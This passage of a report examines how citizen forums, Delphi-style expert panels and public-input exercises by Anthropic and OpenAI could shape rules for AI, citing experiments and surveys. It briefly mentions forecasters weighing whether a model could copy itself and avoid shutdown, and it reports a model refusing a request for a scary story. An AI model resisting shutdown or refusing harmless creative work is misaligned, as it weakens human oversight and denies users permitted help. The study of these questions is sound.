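| Decision | Effect of the forum | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a centre for Syrian refugees | 0.09 | 0.13 |
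| Hiring more police or more social workers | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Cutting police or social workers | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The forum helped most when the town was choosing between two benefits, so people who didn't get their preferred option lost little. Many disputes over AI rules look more like the refugee centre case, where the losing side had more at stake.

The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because one focuses on acceptance and the other on fairness. In the begging experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12 but acceptance by only 0.02. Perceived fairness rose by 0.20 among losers and 0.06 among winners. Many losers evidently thought the town had decided fairly but would still resist the decision. In Ireland, a mini-public whose advice prevailed raised acceptance by about 0.06 on the same scale, roughly a seventh of the effect of getting one's way in the begging experiment.

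### Who is won over

Mini-publics most impress people who distrust politicians. In Ireland, a mini-public made a difference only to respondents who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or less out of 10. How strongly respondents felt about basic income, or how important they thought it was, did not matter much.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, found a similar pattern among 2,083 South Koreans. Respondents read about decisions on a new park and a school merger, made with or without a citizen forum. The forum made both decisions seem more legitimate to supporters and opponents. The effect was much stronger among people who thought elites were self-serving or out of touch, and minimal among those who didn't.

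People who distrust politicians do not necessarily want to hand over power. In *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal*, Bächtiger reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people judged mini-publics with different features. Most wanted mini-publics to add to existing institutions and were very reluctant to let them make decisions. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large membership or a large majority behind each recommendation. People who trusted their fellow citizens but not politicians were more likely to support stronger mini-publics, as were people who had taken part in one.

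Outsiders are also more supportive of a mini-public and its conclusions when they see its members as "people like them", according to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien in *How minipublics can help democracy*. That favours choosing members by lot over appointing a panel of professors, but having one's own side in the majority may matter less. When Esaiasson and colleagues told 229 students that representatives from their own group held either a majority or a minority of the seats, neither perceived fairness nor acceptance changed significantly. Acceptance also did not change clearly in two other experiments that compared representatives chosen by lot with elected ones.

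None of these experiments told losers that a known opponent of the rule had helped to write it, the detail that matters most for dissenting stakeholders. The closest evidence is about what losing politicians say afterwards. *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, an online appendix covering 1,394 people on the losing side, reports that a "good loser" message raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points. But a politician lamenting the result also raised them, by 0.22, so perhaps people mainly wanted to hear from their own side. The size of the winning majority made no difference, even though Bächtiger's respondents asked for large majorities. If Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, sat on a panel that upheld OpenAI's campaign ban, a statement from him might do more than ten extra votes to persuade consultants to accept the ban.

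### Hearing from the people who won

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to help people accept decisions that go against them by letting them hear one another. An AI interviewer talked to participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. A language model then predicted how far each person would support a proposal and placed them on a map. Users of the map listened to recordings of at least three people, with low, medium and high support.

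The researchers tested the tool on 181 paid online workers in the United States. The proposals were a minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants. Some people did the interview, some saw the map, some did both and some only voted. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the map raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but that result was only marginally statistically significant. The map did not measurably change support for the policies, so it seems to have made it easier for people to accept decisions they disagreed with.

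The interview made people feel more heard but did not clearly raise their trust. It also weakened the map's effect on trust, to only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more and took defeat harder. The same could happen to a company that consults millions of users through a chatbot, since most of them will lose on something and remember having been asked.

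### A process that only looks fair

The decisions in this experiment were fake. The recorded voices were real, but the researchers had chosen which profiles to show so that average support on the map matched a result they had fixed beforehand. Each participant saw a majority that disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. Some participants correctly suspected that the vote percentages "were not real", but hearing their own recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine.

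Staging the result was a reasonable way to study people on the losing side, and it also shows how far perceived legitimacy can differ from deserved legitimacy. A process deserves to be called legitimate if it heard the people affected and treated them fairly, and it is perceived as legitimate if people believe it did. Survey experiments measure only the belief, and they produce it with a few sentences of description. The description "Randomly chosen citizens heard from experts and voted" would be true even if the assembly's sponsor had picked every expert.

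A sponsor that captures the process might lose little public acceptance, even when people can see the capture. In one of the Swedish classroom experiments, students voted on how to spend real money, and in some classes the experimenter openly favoured the losing option and made everyone vote again. This lowered perceived fairness by only 0.10 and acceptance by 0.14, on scales from 0 to 1. Esaiasson and colleagues quote a warning by Robert MacCoun, who reviewed the research on fair procedures, that liking such procedures leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

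High ratings from the public are therefore poor evidence that a company ran an honest process. Better evidence would show who chose the panel's members, the witnesses and the wording. An experimenter could test whether the public cares about these choices by telling half the respondents who made them and checking whether a company-controlled panel then loses its advantage in the ratings.

### From imagined decisions to AI rules

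None of these experiments varies how an AI rule or a model's guidelines were made. The closest topics they cover are hiring and wages, and nearly all the decision-makers in them are governments. The findings about trust suggest a mini-public might help a technology company more than a government, because in the Swiss survey only 10% of people trusted such companies to develop AI responsibly. But people who distrust a company may assume it has rigged its own panel.

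Another weakness is that respondents read only short texts. After answering the questions, 22% of the Irish respondents could not say correctly whether a mini-public had been involved, and 40% got the final decision wrong. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything. But in a real dispute people would pay even less attention, and some would first hear about the panel from a lobbyist attacking it.

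When Swedish students imagined choosing between a donation to charity and a class party, getting their way raised acceptance by just over 0.5. When classes actually had about $290 to spend, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.36. Imagined decisions may therefore also exaggerate how much people mind losing, at least when the stakes are a party and they have just discussed it with classmates.

The most serious gap is between attitudes and compliance, which Kim and colleagues consider hard to measure in a hypothetical scenario. Most people who answer these surveys would not have to change what they do under a rule on AI. The campaigns and developers that would have to change may care far more about the outcome, and they can hire lawyers to contest the rule. A company could study compliance directly. For example, when ChatGPT refuses to write a campaign message, OpenAI could truthfully tell a random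 half of users how it made the rule, then count how many in each half try to get round it.

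## Structured elicitation from experts who disagree

OpenAI could test whether users accept its ban on campaign messages, but their acceptance would not show that the ban reduces deception. The company would need specialists to judge that, and specialists disagree. If they meet in person, the most senior or talkative may sway the group regardless of the evidence. Structured elicitation methods collect each expert's judgement privately, usually as a number or a rating, and then show it to the other experts anonymously, along with the reasons for it.

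### Delphi, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare. In each round, experts answer questions privately and give their reasons. Before the next round, they see a summary that often includes the median and spread of the answers, along with the reasons but no names. Experts whose answers are far from the median may then explain why they are keeping them, and the rounds continue until a stopping rule is met.

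When experts respond anonymously in writing, readers can't tell whether an objection came from a doctoral student or a famous professor, and experts can change their minds without anyone noticing. The experts' written reasons can also reveal facts that only one member knows, which groups in laboratory studies often failed to mention. But an expert can't easily question someone whose reasoning seems odd, and a company's employee can repeat the company's position without having to defend it.

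Some organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, some when enough experts agree, and some when the answers stop changing. Suppose four experts put the chance that campaigns would evade a ban at 10%, 10%, 80% and 80%, and give the same answers in the next round. An organiser waiting for agreement would run another round, but one waiting for the answers to stop changing would end there and report that the panel had split.

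### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts talk between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the members discuss why they differ. They then estimate again in private, without having to agree, and the facilitator averages the results.

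The discussion is useful partly because experts often answer different questions without realising it. If one expert estimates that 5% of campaign emails are written by AI and another says 60%, the second may be counting every email that staff checked for grammar with a chatbot. In a 2018 test by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and both improved in the second round.

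### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging gives every expert the same influence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a midpoint, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

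Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were perfectly calibrated would depart from this pattern at least as much by chance. If the four counts for an expert are 3, 7, 7 and 3, the calculation is

2 × 20 × [2 × 0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.45)] ≈ 6.1

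A value at least this large has a probability of about 0.10 under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The organiser multiplies the score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. In the example below, the experts also estimated the chance that most campaigns would ignore a rule requiring labels on AI-written messages.

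| Expert | True answers below, in lower half, in upper half, above | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight | Chance that most campaigns ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 83% | 10% |
| Second | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 30% |
| Third | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 3 | 0% | 90% |

A simple average gives 43%, while the weighted average is about 13%. The third expert gives the most precise answers, which people in a meeting might have taken as a sign of authority, but is wrong far too often and so has almost no influence on the weighted average.

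Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, although equal weighting was somewhat better calibrated on the questions held back. The method depends on the test questions resembling the real one. An organiser could test experts on how often advertisers obeyed earlier labelling rules, but no test question closely resembles a question about human extinction.

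### Accuracy and conformity

Delphi usually improves on simpler methods, but not by much. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi was more accurate than the average of members' first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these studies had students answer general-knowledge questions. Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong later compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings on ten factual questions. Delphi was more accurate on two and about as accurate on the other eight, but people preferred meeting in person.

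One explanation for the improvement is that members who know more hold firm while those who know less move towards them. However, people who merely feel sure also hold firm, and people may move just because they dislike being the odd one out. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested this in a Delphi study on the goals of a school of education, published in 1971. They told participants that the group had rated one item highly when its actual rating was low. In the next round, participants rated the item well above average.

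Converging answers are therefore weak evidence that a panel has learned anything. An organiser can get better evidence by publishing the first-round answers and asking everyone who changes their answer to name the argument that persuaded them. A panel can also seem to reach agreement because its dissenters left. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites studies in which more than 90% of members left between rounds. It also criticises consensus methods for losing the conditions that experts attach to their answers. For example, an expert who would accept AI campaign messages only if voters could report them may have to tick "somewhat agree", the same answer as someone who would accept them without conditions.

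### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to find out why people disagree so much about whether AI will destroy humanity. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

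Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI and 11 were sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated online, made forecasts and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other side, mostly with a moderator.

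| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes one of several severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
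| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of this small change came from the debate.

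Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. Both sides expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how soon it would arrive, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

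Participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worried person whose forecast is 25%. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these two forecasts average to the original one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25), but learning whether the event happened would be informative.

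One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the worried group would be reassured if there were none. But participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical opposing pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Each group also found it informative whether its own peers would change their minds, so some people may have been relying partly on their peers' judgement.

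*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their theories but often ended up with a more precise idea of where each one applied.

Someone writing rules can sometimes act once experts have made their disagreement more precise, even if they haven't resolved it. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If both camps want to know whether a model can avoid shutdown, they can support a rule requiring companies to test for it, even if they expect different results.

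### How the forecasts have fared

The sceptics came from an earlier tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

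This doesn't show that the worried camp is right about catastrophe. Experts also expected faster change in green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate as a result. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to forecasters' views on long-term risk. Cooke's weights would therefore not settle the argument between the two camps. The tournament does support combining forecasts, since the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual one.

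Forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A rule-writer relying on these experts would have expected to have decades to prepare for AI this capable.

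Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the average forecast would hide both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

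The panel's members have since moved closer together without a debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters may have changed their minds more in response to events than the sceptics did after eight weeks of argument, though the questions were very different.

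Readers can also easily misinterpret a survey of experts, as happened with this panel. One question asked members what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It is a mistake to read a forecast that 25% will choose "rapid" as a 25% chance of rapid progress, because the forecaster may be certain that the panel will split. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed out this mistake.

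### Agreement about safety practices

Experts can also rate proposed rules. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one specialists replied, about half of whom worked at AGI companies, and each rated up to 50 statements.

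On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. About 98% wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Employees of the AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics or campaigners did, which is evidence against the idea that companies oppose every restriction. But the employees were less supportive of telling a government before releasing a powerful model, averaging 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

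Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. "Commission an outside audit" doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether a bad result stops the release, and a company and its critics would probably disagree on these points. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and nobody revised their answers after seeing other people's. The survey therefore showed where experts already agreed, but not whether they would still agree after working out the details.

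The researchers also acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. They suggest that later surveys include specialists in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and people earlier in their careers. The sample also left out ordinary users, although they would have to live with the risks that the practices don't remove.

### How thresholds remove contested items

Many Delphi panels keep a recommendation only if a set share of members support it, commonly 70% or 80%. In Schuett and colleagues' results, the least popular statement was that companies should notify one another before releasing powerful models. About 42% agreed, 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. A 70% threshold would delete the statement even though about three times as many people supported it as opposed it, and readers of the final list would not know that anyone had proposed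 it.

A consensus threshold can dilute a set of rules without anyone bargaining. This is probably most common in guidelines, which need a finished list. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline on reporting clinical trials of AI, began with 29 candidate items, consulted 103 people in a two-stage Delphi survey and held a meeting at which an item needed 80% support. The final guideline had 14 new items. The process is partly meant to drop or merge weak suggestions, but a threshold cannot separate bad ideas from good ones that some members would find burdensome.

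FUTURE-AI, published in 2025, is a broader guideline for medical AI. A consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries, including ethicists and social scientists as well as doctors and AI researchers, developed it over about two years through repeated rounds of feedback. They agreed on 30 recommendations under six principles, including fairness, robustness and explainability. The recommendations are useful because they specify what developers should check and when, including whether a system works equally well for different groups of patients. But the guideline sets no general limit on how much performance may differ between groups, so a hospital that finds its system is 4 percentage points less accurate for one group still has to decide whether to use it.

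An organiser can avoid losing contested items by publishing them with how many people took each side and why. Snohomish County's assembly did something similar by printing proposals that had majority support but less than 80%.

### Delphi studies of AI governance

A Policy Delphi is designed to map disagreement instead of reducing it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to ask European specialists about the future of AI regulation. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Participants rated proposals for both desirability and probability. They considered some policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, desirable but unlikely, a distinction that an ordinary measure of agreement would not have shown.

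The experts did agree that enforcement would matter more than scope or technical details to whether European AI law stays useful. But only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the companies that would face enforcement had little say. The researchers also changed most of the questions between rounds and gave the experts only a general account of the first-round results. The study therefore records the experts' opinions but provides no evidence about whether feedback changes them.

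*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025 to rank 24 risks. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical precautions, five remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and extreme concentration of power. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility for prevention to AI developers and those who govern them.

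These figures depend on the definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken literally, that equates one death with a loss of $100,000, whereas US regulators commonly value preventing a death at over $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms might not be equivalent. They also found that experts struggled to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, because the scale had no category for harm to them. The thresholds and the scale therefore contained value judgements made before any expert answered a question.

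The ranking can still help governments decide which risks to examine. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares it with U.S. federal documents to find risks that worry experts but that existing rules barely address. This is a sensible use of a Delphi study because it identifies a gap without treating the ranking as a decision about how to fill it.

### The International AI Safety Report

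The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the independent experts controlled the content.

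The contributors do not have to agree on every question, and the report does not recommend particular policies. Where they disagree, the text describes the competing views and what evidence is missing. For example, the 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that AI at the time could not escape human control, but disagreement about whether it might do so within several years. Some experts found this implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

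This approach protects minority views better than a voting threshold, because a well-supported objection can stay in the text even if few people share it. But "some experts" could mean three people or sixty, and a politician can choose whichever group is convenient. The writers could reduce this problem by asking contributors for private estimates and publishing the full range next to the prose.

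### What experts can settle, and who chooses them

Experts are most useful on questions that evidence could eventually answer, such as how often a system fails, whether an audit would detect a hidden capability, or what a test would cost. Even on these questions, a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that two do not, but you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A panel that reported both numbers would tell a regulator more than a panel that reported a single figure between them, and would show that the hidden sides were worth inspecting.

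Accurate estimates cannot settle whose interests count. Experts could estimate how many deceptive messages OpenAI's ban prevents and how many honest ones it blocks, but their opinions on whether that trade-off is good have no more authority than those of Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, or a voter.

Whoever chooses the experts can therefore influence the answer through both the experts' forecasts and their values. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, and may make it harder to notice. Suppose every sceptic in the adversarial collaboration had given a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and every worried participant 20%. A panel of 12 sceptics and 10 worried people would have a median of 0.12%. Replacing two sceptics with worried people would raise it to 20%, without anyone changing their mind or breaking the procedure's rules.

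Sponsors often help with the selection. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants and some of the material the sceptics read. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, though they state that the bank did not influence the results. Neither arrangement proves capture by the sponsor, and the adversarial collaboration was open about recruiting two opposed camps. The risk of capture is greater when a panel presents itself simply as "the experts". That description also hid a dispute over industry's share of the seats in the EU's expert group on AI.

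A convenor could let the rule's supporters and opponents each nominate part of the panel, and then publish the results for each part separately. Readers could then see whether a recommendation had support from both sides or depended on how many seats each side received.

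## Public input into the rules AI companies write for their models

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave, then tried to turn the answers into rules. Anthropic discarded proposals that divided people, and OpenAI left most of the disagreements for later study.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 the list had 58 principles, which employees had chosen, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that wants the public to have more say over AI, the company tested what would happen if the public wrote the list instead. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

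1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this requirement had produced many confused statements.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after voting on 30.
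3. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and anything it judged hateful, meaningless, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.
4. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and found two groups.
5. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles.
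6. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. During training, a grader model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle.

The organisers had to make many judgement calls, which Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes with unusual openness. For example, they deleted a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI because it was about who could have access, and they wanted principles about a chatbot's values. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

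### How the score treats disagreement

To measure support across the two groups, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. The cut-off in the real exercise was 0.723.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
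|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| Second | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 | Dropped |
| Third | 56% | 56% | 56% | 0.31 | Dropped |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but the second fails because half of the smaller group doesn't support it. The score therefore protects a minority from a majority four times its size. It is also very demanding, because even if the two groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723). People who pass count against a statement as much as people who disagree, so a statement with 80% support in both groups and no opponents would score 0.64 and fail.

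The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. They wanted a text of similar length because they knew their training method worked with one. If Anthropic's document had been longer, the public's proposals would have needed less agreement to be included.

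Two statements split the groups most clearly. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, 56% of participants agreed and 25% disagreed that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, while 58% agreed and 27% disagreed that it should actively address historical injustices and systemic biases. Neither statement entered the constitution. Democracy Technologies attributes this to the lack of consensus, but both would have failed even if the two groups had voted identically, because a statement's score can never exceed the share of all participants who agree with it, and both shares were below the cutoff.

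The researchers also dropped two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written these four statements themselves so that the starting list would include some controversial ideas. Participants' own proposals were mostly much less controversial, so a process without a starting list might have recorded less disagreement than existed.

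A model trained without a disputed statement about historical injustice still has to answer questions on the subject, and it will do so according to its other principles and whatever it learned earlier in training. Leaving the statement out is therefore not neutral, because the people who preferred those default answers got them without having to persuade anyone.

### What the public's principles changed

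About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public's constitution had no close match for Anthropic's principles about suiting children or not appearing to give medical advice.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. They rated Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means they would choose it about 53% of the time. This difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant.

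The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race and disability, though Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small". Both models answered opinion surveys more like liberals than like conservatives. The public's model resembled every political group slightly less, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Some differences in the models' behaviour can be traced to particular principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model said it had no view. But the public had also voted for a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. Most people who voted for that principle probably didn't want such a refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge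 that they could have shown participants examples of how a model might behave.

Other principles hardly constrain a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the most "acceptable" one and the most "worthwhile" one. Statements like these score well because nobody has a reason to object. Principles can also conflict. Under one, the model should go along with questions "without filter", but another forbids advice on breaking the law. The researchers left the model to work out such trade-offs, which are the hardest part of writing a rule.

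Anthropic did not release the model. According to its model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company later used the exercise to add one principle, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution. The exercise therefore changed the constitution, but Anthropic took only one of the 75 principles, and hardly anyone would oppose it.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

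In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than principles. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers. Participants did not read the Model Spec, but a language model ranked the same answers by applying it.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

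Readers can learn little about dissent from an average of 80%. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80% of people prefer one and 20% the other. A ranking that always follows the majority preference will match people's choices 80% of the time, and no single ranking can do better. OpenAI's figure could therefore describe a Spec that follows majority opinion perfectly and goes against one person in five every time, or one that often departs from what nearly everyone wants. Readers would need to know how often the participants agreed with one another to tell which is the case.

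The figure also depends on the model that applied the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec's wording leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. The Economist compared 25 leading models with a survey covering 88 countries, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

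OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. Only the researcher noticed that people would value a chatbot that picked up indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method would not scale to millions of participants, because one researcher could not read all their answers.

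The automated method also protects minorities less than Anthropic's score does. A change that pleases 70% of people and annoys 30% can raise average agreement, but it would fail Anthropic's cut-off. OpenAI said it was focusing on preferences that participants shared. It acknowledged that their disagreements could reveal cultural divides where no single default would satisfy everyone, and left these for future research.

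The company adopted only some of the resulting changes. It did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it could not be sure it had understood them correctly.

### Whether anyone deliberated

Neither exercise was structured deliberation in the full sense, because the participants did not discuss anything. Polis users saw one another's statements but could not reply, ask for reasons or question an expert. OpenAI's participants did not see what the others thought. Meta's forums, by contrast, were deliberative polls.

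Participants in Anthropic's exercise just submitted statements and voted. Anthropic called this an "online deliberation process", but Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective public voice. OpenAI likewise accepts that people need more context and time to deliberate, because its participants judged each answer without weighing principles against each other. For example, someone could approve of a chatbot writing erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that lonely users would become dependent on it.

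Discussion might have affected OpenAI's decision to overrule participants who wanted to allow more tailored political content. They had considered one user's request at a time, and an election official could have explained the risk of large-scale targeting. They might then have changed their minds, and if not, OpenAI would have needed a better reason to overrule them.

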